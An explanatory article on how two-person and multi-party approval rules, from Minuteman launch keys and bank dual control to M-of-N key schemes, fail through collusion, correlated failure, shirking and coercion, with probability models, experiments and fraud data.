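# How two-person and multi-party approval rules fail in practice

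## What two-person and multi-party approval rules are

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a dangerous or valuable act, each able to notice and stop a wrong act by the other. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults and payments, and software companies to the computers that run their most important services. Some versions require more than two people, or any three of seven named people. All are meant to prevent one person from completing the act alone.

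The launch of a Minuteman, the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile, is probably the best-known case. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at Delta One, a control center with a crew of two. If the President ordered a launch, an alarm would sound and a coded message would come over the loudspeakers. According to another National Park Service account, the two officers had to agree that the message was authentic before they took two keys out of a locked red box. Each officer put one key into his own console. The commander read out the codes, the deputy repeated them, and they turned their keys together. The switches were twelve feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles would launch only after a second "vote" came from another launch center or an airborne command center. According to 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates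 weapon system reliability*, Minuteman III crews still worked on this principle in 2016. A key turn sent one launch vote, and two different votes enabled a launch.

The 12-foot distance guarantees only that two people are present. Before that, both officers have to use their judgment to agree that the order is real. Neither has any say in whether launching is a good idea, because only the President could authorize a launch. The rule therefore applies to how the order is carried out and does not check the President's decision to give it.

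### What the rule is meant to stop

These rules are mainly meant to stop a lone insider, someone with legitimate access who decides to misuse it. Careful hiring does not remove this risk. Ross Anderson (2020) reports in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that banks in the English-speaking world used to sack about 1% of their staff each year, typically for minor embezzlement, and that nobody found an effective way to predict which employees would turn dishonest. A divorce or a hated new manager could be enough to make a loyal employee do so.

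The rule can also catch honest mistakes, since a second person may notice that the first has picked up the wrong part or typed an extra zero. And it limits what a thief can do with one stolen credential (a password, key or badge that a system accepts as proof of identity), because the thief still has to get the other half of what the act requires.

A two-person rule does not stop two people who agree to do wrong. *Internal Routine and Controls*, part of the manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises US banks, says of vaults with two keys that, if each holder guards their key properly, "only collusion can bypass this control feature". G5 Cyber Security's copy of *NIST SP 800-53*, the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls, advises organizations to consider rotating the people who approve, which can make collusion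 harder. Rotation is an addition to the rule, which by itself assumes that at least one of the two people is honest.

The rule also does little to stop fraud by the people at the top. Anderson observes that in all the famous financial frauds of nine figures or more, senior executives either committed the fraud or were grossly negligent about it. Two signatures from junior staff give little protection when their boss wants the payment made. He also estimates that a bank has to trust thirty or forty people, including the chief executive, the chief dealer and the top system administrators. He advises banks to know who these people are, keep their number down, pay them well and watch them discreetly.

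### The forms of the rule

These rules go by several names because several professions invented much the same thing separately. "Two-man rule" is the older military name. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives "Two-Person Concept", the Air Force's term, as another name. NIST, the US standards institute, has an entry for "two-person control" in its glossary.

Dual control is the banking form of these rules, under which no employee can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The FDIC uses the term for joint custody, in which two people hold separate keys, or halves of a combination, to the place where a bank keeps its reserve cash or blank official checks. Anderson uses it for two people who act together to authorize a transaction.

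Maker-checker is dual control in sequence. One person (the maker) enters a transaction, and another (the checker) approves it before it takes effect. Banks now build this into their software. The FDIC gives the example of a hold on a dormant account, which lets a teller open the account for a customer but requires a second person to authorize any transaction. The agency adds that someone who took no part in these approvals should receive a report of them. It also notes that well-designed automatic controls are generally considered better than manual ones.

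Multi-party authorization is the general software form of these rules. A requester asks for access or for permission to run a command, and the system grants it only after one or more other people, the approvers, agree. Anderson treats the term as a modern synonym for dual control, and the principle is the same. In practice, a software approver usually agrees in advance to something the requester will then do unobserved, whereas two officers in a launch center, or two technicians beside a warhead, watch each other throughout.

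A quorum, or M-of-N rule, names N people or keys and accepts any M of them. For instance, the scheme that protects the master key of the internet's naming system needs 3 of 7. Raising M makes theft harder but lockout more likely. With 3 of 7, a thief has to win over or rob three people, while the owner can lose four keys and still act, but losing a fifth locks everyone out. A two-person rule with only two named people is 2 of 2, so losing a single key locks everyone out.

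Threshold signing enforces a quorum mathematically. A digital signature, which authorizes a cryptocurrency payment or certifies a piece of software, is normally made with one secret key. In a threshold scheme, N people or machines hold shares of that key, and it takes M of those shares to produce a valid signature. If a program instead counts approvals and then uses a complete key, whoever controls the program can use the key without the approvals. Anderson describes the same weakness in bookkeeping systems, where the separation of duties may be "just a skin in the user interface" and technical staff can edit the data underneath. Threshold signing doesn't make the M participants look at what they are signing, however.

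### What the US Air Force asks of a two-person team

The most exacting public statement of the rule is the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), also known as Instruction 91-104. It covers anyone who works on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. The work takes place in "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each member of the team must meet five conditions:

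- certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's scheme for screening people who do nuclear work
- knowledge of the safety and security requirements of the task
- the ability to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure"
- completed training in nuclear surety, the Air Force's word for the safety, security and control of the weapons
- designation for that particular task

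The third condition matters most, because a reliable, cleared and fully awake colleague who does not understand the work would satisfy a rule about presence but would not stop a wrong act. The Air Force wants somebody who would notice the wrong cable going into the wrong socket in time to intervene. Team members must take immediate steps to stop a wrong act, and military personnel who ignore the mandatory parts of the rule break military law. NIST's definitions of *two-person control* and *dual authorization* also require each of the two people to be capable of detecting incorrect procedures in the task at hand. Software can easily confirm that two different accounts approved a request, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the second person understood it.

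The Air Force applies this rule literally. An unqualified visitor, such as an electrician, does not count toward the two and may enter only with a full two-person team as escort. Two people with interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry to the zone may not form one with somebody inside it. The team must report a violation whenever a lone person had the chance to tamper, whether or not anyone did. A team member who briefly drops out of sight has not violated the rule if no weapon or component was within reach. The rule has an emergency exception for immediate threats to people or to the security of a weapon, but war exercises do not qualify.

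The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced the 2013 instruction, and the US Air Force (2024) still cited it in its December 2024 rules for long-term weapon storage. The newer program keeps the five conditions almost word for word and adds that a commander must authorize the team members and a supervisor must verify that they qualify. The stated purpose changed more. The 2013 instruction aimed to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" commit a wrong act, whereas the 2020 program aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one, which is a weaker promise but a more honest one given how such rules fail.

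Under the newer text, the Air Force also uses locks and seals, so it does not rely only on two people watching each other. A storage area for critical components must have either two padlocks, with no one person able to open both, or one lock with two separate combinations. During one type of missile maintenance, the team splits the two combinations to a door, closes it with a numbered seal, and checks the number with someone off-site both when sealing the door and when breaking the seal. Nobody may keep unused seals at the site, presumably because a spare would make it easier to hide a break-in.

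### Dual control in banks

Banks reached a similar position through bookkeeping. In Anderson's account, dual control is part of a system that also includes double-entry books and audit, and it makes little sense without them.

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two books, as a credit in one and a debit in the other. A firm that sells $100 of goods on credit enters a $100 credit in its sales account and a $100 debit in its account of money owed by customers. When the customer pays, the firm credits the second account and debits cash. The totals should cancel out at the close of each day. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the different books, so a book that one clerk falsified would no longer match a colleague's, and most frauds needed two or more people. Audits addressed collusion between clerks through a yearly examination and through inspectors who could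 arrive unannounced and have every book balanced before the staff went home.

The computerized version works the same way. A programmer who wants a bigger bank balance cannot just type in a larger number, because the ledgers would no longer sum to zero and an alarm would go off. The money has to come out of another account, whose owner may complain. To guard against frauds that need daily attention, the FDIC also says every employee should be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year while somebody else does the work. Most of the benefit is lost if the work waits for the employee's return.

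Anderson sums up the whole approach as "prevent – detect – recover", and his account of when banks rely on each part is useful well beyond banking. A cashier can easily pocket cash, so the bank counts the cash every day. With a letter of guarantee, one bank promises to cover a loan that another bank has made. If the guarantee is corrupt, the first bank may learn of it only when the borrower defaults, long after the money has gone, so banks don't let any single manager issue one. Two-person approval is worth the extra work where detection would come late and recovery would be hard.

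Elsewhere, he is less enthusiastic about shared approval. He thinks it often matters less than functional separation, in which people do different and complementary parts of a job. For example, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, a third matches the invoice and a fourth signs the check. This divides knowledge as well as access, and nobody's only role is to agree. The drawback is that the separation has to be designed into each application, where it tends to be obscure and less well tested.

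### Six steps, and how each one fails

All these rules, from the launch center to the software company, have the same six steps. Somebody makes a request, the approver sees some display of it, judges it and approves it, and then a person or machine carries out the act and something records it. The table shows these steps for an ordinary company payment.

| Step | In a company payment | How the step fails |
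| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A clerk enters a payment | An impostor, or a thief with a stolen credential, makes the request |
| Display | The approver's screen shows payee and amount | The screen shows something other than what the system will do |
| Judgement | The approver compares the payment with the invoice | The approver does not look, or cannot tell right from wrong |
| Approval | The approver confirms under a separate login | One person holds both logins, the two collude, somebody forces the approver, or no approver is available |
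| Execution | The bank releases the money | The system acts without the approval, or somebody goes around it |
| Record | Ledgers and logs keep who did what | Nobody reads the record, or the culprit can change it |

Anderson gives real cases for several rows. Feezan Hameed stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank between 2013 and 2015. Two members of staff he had corrupted picked out the companies to target. He posed as the bank on the phone and asked the victims for a security code, claiming it would prove who they were. The code released a batch of payments he had already set up, so the victims approved payments they never saw. Execution failed in California when banks installed new check-processing equipment and began to ignore customers' instructions that checks needed two signatures. The record failed at a bank that did not audit changes of address, where a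 cashier found that he could change a customer's address, issue an extra card and change the address back.

Later steps tend not to catch an early failure. If the display shows false information, a careful approver will agree in good faith, the software will carry out the act, and the log will show a properly approved transaction. A good record can sometimes make up for an earlier failure, but only after the act. In Anderson's example, a system administrator creates two fictitious users and has them jointly approve a large payment. Balancing the books a day or two later, together with money-laundering checks at the receiving bank, catches the administrator.

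Most of the failures in the table let through an action that should have been stopped, but an absent approver blocks one that should go ahead. Organizations respond by requiring fewer approvals or by adding an emergency route, known as break-glass access, which skips normal approval and leaves the checking for later. Anderson gives the example of a cash machine network that goes down at the weekend, when the engineer on call gets into the live system from home to repair it. The bank logs the access, and its auditors' review of those logs is the only check on what the engineer did.

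### Adoption by AI companies

AI companies adopted the idea from banks and large technology firms to protect their models from theft and misuse. In July 2023 the AI developer Anthropic called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and each person must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic was still putting this in place, so the statement shows little beyond what the company intended at the time.

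## How much protection a second approver adds

By basic probability, a second approver adds a lot of protection if the two approvers fail independently. Approvers in the same company rarely fail independently, so the benefit is usually much smaller.

### Capture and lockout

Suppose each of N approvers has the same chance, p, of ending up under an attacker's control, whether through a bribe, a threat or a stolen credential, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance that the attacker gets one particular group of k approvers and nobody else is p^k × (1−p)^(N−k). There are C(N,k) groups of that size, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. An M-of-N rule fails if the attacker gets M approvers or more, so the chance of capture is a sum over every k from M to N:

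P(capture) = Σ C(N,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(N−k), for k = M, M+1, …, N

For a 2-of-3 rule with p = 5%, there are three ways to get exactly two approvers, each with probability 0.05² × 0.95, and one way to get all three, with probability 0.05³. The total is about 0.73%.

The same formula gives the risk of lockout. The owner needs M working keys, so losing N−M+1 keys locks them out. For lockout, p is the chance of losing one key, and the sum starts at N−M+1. Both risks therefore depend on the same choice of M and N. The table assumes, for illustration, that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost.

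| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

Going from one key to 2-of-2 makes capture twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the risk of lockout. Compared with 2-of-2, adding a third key holder while still requiring only two keys triples the capture risk and cuts the lockout risk by a factor of about 13. Requiring all three keys makes capture least likely, but it locks the owner out one time in seven. Under that rule, a single lost key made the result of the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election unreadable.

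Capture and lockout are equally likely in the rows where M is a bare majority of N. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret*, the 1979 paper that introduced threshold schemes for keys, recommends a bare majority. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the owner can lose two pieces and a thief can steal two of the remaining three, and the thief still cannot rebuild the key. Storing copies of the key in several places would protect against loss but give thieves more places to find it.

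The low lockout figures hold only while all N keys work. Brooker (2019), writing about computer systems, asks whether a system that has lost a component can still carry the load. A 2-of-3 scheme that has lost one key still works, but it has become 2-of-2, and its risk of lockout stays at 9.75% until somebody notices the loss and replaces the key.

### Approvers who fail together

The classic argument for backups also assumes that they fail independently. Jonathan Bendor, cited in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, imagines a car with two separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Both fail together one time in 100, and with a third circuit the car loses all its brakes one time in 1,000. Martin Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), made the general claim that arithmetic increases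 in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. But Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema write in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (2004) that independent failure is "rarely the case", since two components may have to bear the same load. They add that a backup generally still makes failure less likely.

A correlation, r, measures how far two approvers fail together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always share the same fate. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability p, the covariance is the chance of both minus p², and r is that covariance divided by p(1−p). Rearranging gives:

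P(both) = p² + r · p(1−p)

If an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each approver (p = 5%) and the correlation between the two captures is 0.2 (r = 0.2), the chance of capturing both is 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if the captures were independent. Once the attacker has one approver, there is a 24% chance that they have the other too. Requiring a second approver therefore makes a successful attack about four times less likely, compared with twenty times if the captures were independent.

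Correlation increases the chance that both approvers fail by a larger factor when each one is more reliable. At p = 1%, the same r of 0.2 raises that chance from 0.01% to 0.21%, about twentyfold. So when individuals are carefully vetted, most of the remaining risk comes from weaknesses they share.

In an ordinary company there are plenty of these:

- **The same manager** can press both approvers to agree.
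- **The same office** exposes both to one intruder, and one fire or power cut can make both unavailable.
- **The same laptop image**, the standard software that a company installs on every machine, carries the same flaw to both laptops.
- **The same login provider**, the service that confirms who an employee is, lets anyone who controls it log in as both people.
- **The same approval screen** can show both of them the same false request.

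These are common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates failures with a common external cause from those in which one failure brings on the next. A breach of the login provider is a common external cause. If a thief takes over one approver's email and uses it to talk the other into agreeing, the first failure leads to the second. Giving the approvers separate login systems would help against the breach but might not help against the email attack.

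A common cause also sets a minimum risk that adding approvers cannot reduce. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker breaks into the login provider and gets every account, on top of the 5% risk for each person. The capture risk for 3-of-5 then rises from 0.12% to about 0.62%. Requiring all five to approve would lower it only to 0.50%. Moving two of the five to a different login provider and requiring four approvals would help much more, because the break-in would then yield at most three accounts. Threshold signing has the same limit. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) describes schemes that can stay secure when an attacker controls some of the machines, but not if one software flaw opens all of them.

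Nobody seems to have published a value of r for approvers, but nuclear engineers have long needed something similar. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) adjusts the chance that a second human action fails according to how much it depends on the first, using five levels from zero to complete dependence. THERP's equations for low, moderate and high dependence amount to setting r at 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. At those values, a checker who would miss 5% of errors when working alone misses about 10%, 19% or 53% of the errors that a colleague has already missed. These values were not measured, and Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* proposes revising them with experimental results.

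Dependence can also make a second approver more effective. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) includes cases where an error makes later success more likely, as when a clerk's obvious slip puts the approver on guard. The errors are then negatively correlated, and the two people both fail less often than multiplying their individual error rates suggests.

### Two checkers who each work less

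An approver also has to notice bad requests, and how carefully people check depends on who else is checking. If one careful checker catches 90% of bad requests, adding a second who is equally careful and independent reduces the share missed from 10% to 1%, provided either can stop a request. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 65%, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, which is more than the one careful checker missed alone.

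If two checkers work independently, each one's catch rate would have to fall from 90% to about 68% before the pair was no better than a single checker at 90%, so a mild loss of care would still leave the pair well ahead. If the checkers also tend to miss the same requests, with a correlation of r = 0.2, the pair loses its advantage once each catch rate has fallen to 75%.

This assumes that one refusal blocks the request. If a request needs approval from only one of three people, and a refused requester can ask the next, a bad request gets approved 27% of the time even when all three are careful checkers.

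Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when the harm from checkers relaxing outweighs the benefit of adding another checker. In this model, n checkers each choose how carefully to look for an error. Looking carefully takes effort, and all the checkers suffer the same penalty, B, if an error gets through. Let e be the chance that there is an error and m each checker's chance of missing it. One checker's extra care makes a difference only when all the others miss the error, so its marginal benefit is e · m^(n−1) · B. As n grows, that benefit shrinks, so each checker looks less carefully and m rises.

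The whole team fails with probability e · m^n. Cheng proves that this probability falls as the team grows only if the marginal cost of care falls by more than 1% when m rises by 1%.

Two simple assumptions about effort show how much depends on this condition. If halving one's miss rate always takes the same extra effort, the elasticity is exactly 1 and extra checkers don't reduce the share of errors missed. Where one checker would miss 10% of errors, two would each miss 32% and three would each miss 46%, so every team would still miss 10%. If each further halving takes twice as much effort as the last, the elasticity is 2. Two checkers then each miss about 22% and together miss 4.6%, which is better than 10% but well short of the 1% they would achieve if each were as careful as a lone checker. The model assumes a shared penalty, and a checker who is personally accountable for each miss has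 much less reason to rely on a colleague.

People can also rely on each other's checks even when they aren't trying to save effort. In 1994, two US fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, recounts that the procedure required both pilots to identify the helicopters independently. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

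### Sagan's case against more guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told Congress that US nuclear sites needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: common-cause failure (which he calls common-mode error), social shirking and overcompensation.

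Sagan illustrates common-mode error with jet engines. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. In the passage that Farnam Street reprints, he assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If each engine had a 5% chance of failing, a plane with one engine would crash 5% of the time, a plane with two about 4.1%, and a plane with three about 5.9%, so adding the third engine would make the plane less safe. Sagan says that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to put only two engines on the 777.

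For guards, the equivalent of the engine fire is an insider who helps the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written by Matthew Bunn and Sagan for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

The analogy between guards and approvers holds only in part. An extra guard gets a weapon and access to the site, and may be able to do great damage alone. If the rule requires an extra approver's consent in addition to everyone else's, that person gets only a veto, and if corrupt can block good requests but cannot get a bad one approved. The danger Sagan describes still applies if the new approver can also read the secret, or if the rule adds an eligible approver without raising M, the number of approvals required, as in the change from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3.

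The checkers' reduced effort in the two-checker example is called social shirking. Sagan points out that engineers based their theory of redundancy on machine parts, which, unlike guards, are not aware of one another.

Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because a safeguard exists. In Sagan's example, laws that required child-resistant caps on aspirin led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out. He reads the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger the same way. A joint in the booster rocket had two rubber seals, and four senior managers at the manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold weakened both. Others instead blame pressure to launch or a culture that had come to treat warning signs as normal. For an approval rule, the corresponding mistake would be to let many more people request something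 dangerous because every request now needs a second signature.

### The replies, and when redundancy helps

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other and adds to Sagan's list of such effects, noting that overtime tires people and hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks. His main objection is that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

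| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, protection collapses at six guards, which is hard to reconcile with the many sites that employ far more. But adding a second guard helps in every column, including his. This is weak support for two-person rules, since all the numbers are assumptions, but it suggests that shirking is a stronger argument against a fourth or fifth signature than against a second.

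Bunn also argues that a larger guard force can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run, whereas a larger force may stand and fight. One traitor among five defenders is a disaster against three attackers, but one among 20 should matter little. A very small force may also have too few people to run a two-person rule.

Other replies questioned whether spare parts are the right comparison. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. The objection, as Ghaffarzadegan (2008) summarizes it in *How a System Backfires*, is that an added guard cannot necessarily perform the whole function of a backup. The same is true of an approver who does not understand the request. Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, thought a site's culture mattered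 more than its headcount, and that more guards would improve little at a badly run plant.

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms (infiltration, shirking and overcompensation) in a computer simulation. Managers in the simulation hire guards whenever security seems too low, and the chance of infiltration rises steeply once there are more guards than the managers can supervise. When the model included infiltration, security first improved and then fell, and the managers made it worse by hiring more guards. Shirking alone wasted money but did not reduce security. That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, so enough hiring always makes up the loss. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but it encouraged managers to open more risky facilities until they had little margin left. Security stayed close to its target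 when the managers expanded supervision along with the guard force.

Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, reject the general claim that redundancy backfires. They argue that its value depends on how common shared failures are, how much redundancy already exists, and what adding more would cost. They calculate a boundary beyond which another component isn't worth adding, and they think engineers would do better to remove common causes than to disparage redundancy. Applied to approvals, this favors choosing a second approver with a separate manager and login system over adding a third who shares both with the first two.

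Where a particular organization falls relative to that boundary has to be measured. Bunn suggested comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage with laser-tag weapons. But he noted that the defenders know when a test is under way, and people who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

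## Collusion between approvers and coercion of them

A two-person rule can't stop two approvers who collude, so it works only if a thief has trouble finding a partner. Finding one is likely to be hard because the thief has to propose a crime to a colleague who may refuse and report it. A colleague who accepts will want a share, may back out, and can later confess in return for leniency. Neither of them can go to court if the other cheats. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) puts this weakness of corrupt deals at the center of the economics of bribery.

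How much protection this gives depends on whether people who refuse also report the approach. Suppose one colleague in ten would join in, and half of those who refuse would report it. A thief who asks one person after another then has an 18% chance of finding a partner before somebody reports them. In general, if q is the share who would join and s is the share of refusers who would report, the chance is q / (q + (1−q)·s). If only one refuser in ten reports, the thief's chance rises to 53%, even though colleagues are just as likely to refuse. Honest staff who stay silent can therefore increase the risk as much as a few more dishonest colleagues would. A thief who can get hold of a colleague's password, as investigators alleged at India's Punjab National Bank, doesn't need to recruit anyone.

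### Two officials and one briber

Much of Europe calls the two-person rule the four-eyes principle, and anti-corruption bodies often recommend it. Schikora found no theory or data behind the recommendation and tested the rule with 192 people at a University of Munich laboratory.

In the experiment, a client offers an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter triples. The official can reject or accept it. An official who accepts can then keep the bribe and do nothing, or do the client a favor that costs the official 4 units, earns the client 16 and costs the public 24. The "public" was either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

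In half of the sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. Each chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed they could chat online for a minute. If the chat didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

With one official, 25% of possible deals went through. With two, 47% went through when each official received the whole tripled bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials each had a 25% chance of going along and decided independently, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded. Under the correlation formula for approvers who fail together, even perfect correlation would raise that only to 25%, so being in a pair must have changed how people behaved.

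The records of their decisions suggest how. In roughly a third of deals, the two officials at first disagreed about doing the favor. The one who wanted to do it won 73% of those disagreements when both received the full bribe and 53% when they split it, although the other could have blocked the favor by continuing to refuse. About 12% of the statements in their chats mentioned the harm to others, and in most of those conversations an official then argued for cooperating with the briber. Pairs also bargained better than single officials. They turned down small bribes and rewarded large ones more often, which taught the client to pay more. By Schikora's estimates, a bribe of 2 units succeeded 9% of the time with a pair and 15% with a single official facing the same incentives, while a bribe of 10 succeeded 92% of the time with a pair and 72% with a single official.

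Other experiments had mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when taking them. In a laboratory game, however, requiring two people on the briber's side to agree reduced bribes when the game was repeated, but not when it was played once. That game included a small chance of being caught and thrown out of the experiment, whereas Schikora's officials paid only a fixed cost. It is also unclear how much the chat mattered. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, compared pairs of bribe-takers with and without communication and found no significant effect. *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff, 2015) nonetheless includes the four-eyes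 principle among six examples of standard anti-corruption measures that it criticizes as costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

A two-person rule relies mainly on one official having to sound out the other, and the Munich experiment left out that step. The client approached both officials at once, and an official who objected could refuse but could not report anybody. The instructions also did not mention bribery, participants earned about €14 on average, and nobody could lose a job. The experiment is good evidence that a veto is weak once both people know about a profitable opportunity and can't report each other, but it provides little evidence about how often two employees end up in that situation.

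### Lying for a partner

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, used a sequence closer to maker-checker. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw A's report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise they got nothing. Pairs played 20 rounds, and honest pairs would report a match about 17% of the time. The 20 pairs in the main version reported matches 81.5% of the time, while 36 people who played both roles alone did so 55% of the time.

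Half of the B players reported a match in every round. All five whose A player always reported a six did so, compared with five of the other 15. Neither player had to propose colluding, because an implausible run of sixes was enough of a signal.

Giving the approver no share in the profit reduces collusion but does not eliminate it. When B received a flat €1 whatever happened, matches fell to about 42%, half the rate in the main version but still two and a half times the honest rate. Many B players must therefore have lied purely for their partner's benefit. A bank that pays a checker a fixed salary while the maker earns commission should expect some checkers to help the maker in the same way.

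A follow-up with 236 people in the United Kingdom gave similar results, and doubling the payments made no clear difference. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main version in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and stressed the importance of context. They found a qualitatively similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

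*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), the largest review, pooled 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0% is honest reporting and 100% is the most profitable lie, groups averaged 36%. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. Groups lied less when their lies hurt a third party, and less in field studies than in laboratories.

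These last two findings are a reason not to apply the laboratory numbers directly to a bank vault, where there is a victim and the setting is real. The participants were also young, averaging 26, though some missile crews and software teams may be about that age. A bigger problem is that the review included only experiments in which nobody punished lying, so it can't show how much the fear of dismissal or prison deters collusion.

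### Collusion in detected frauds

Data from actual frauds fill part of this gap. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
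| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of the cases involved collusion, and among these, groups of three or more were more common than pairs. If recruiting each extra partner were as hard as recruiting the first, these larger groups should be much rarer than pairs. Recruiting may get easier once a fraud is established, in which case requiring a third signature would be less likely to fix the weakness of two. Alternatively, large frauds may need more people.

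Not all of these accomplices were people whose approval the fraudster needed. Fellow employees made up 48% of them, vendors 29%, and customers and others the rest. A vendor who sends false invoices takes part in the fraud but can't approve the payment. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses because they can get around more controls, but the chance of a larger gain may also attract more people.

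The survey's main limit is that it includes a fraud only if someone detects it, a certified examiner investigates it, and that examiner chooses to submit it. ACFE itself says that the data do not represent all occupational fraud. Two competent conspirators may never appear in the survey, while large frauds are probably more likely to justify hiring an examiner. Nobody knows which bias is stronger. The survey also omits employees who considered stealing but gave up because a colleague would have to co-sign. The 49% is therefore a share of detected frauds and does not measure the chance that two approvers will collude.

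The survey supports the earlier point about reporting. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Screening looks much weaker, since 88% of perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge.

### Loyalty among missile officers at Malmstrom

Collusion can begin without a plan to steal anything. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that Minuteman launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. Investigators found the messages while looking into a drug case. The Air Force first said that 34 officers had cheated or known about the cheating. Within two weeks the number had reached 92, roughly half of the base's launch officers.

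Most of the officers who cheated could probably have passed without help, since nearly all the launch crews passed when the Air Force retested them. The passing score was 90%, but commanders used test results to decide who got ahead, and officers believed that anything below 100% would hurt their careers. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said they had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass.

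For two-person control, the officers' failure to report the cheating matters more than the cheating itself. Every officer had passed the military's screening for nuclear work, and the two-person system assumes that one crew member will act against another when necessary. But reporting a friend over a test that both would have passed anyway could end the friend's career, while the benefit to nuclear safety seemed remote. An officer who had accepted an answer once, or had watched others do so, also had something to hide. Each small favor therefore made officers less likely to report, and the group came to collude without anyone having to recruit the others.

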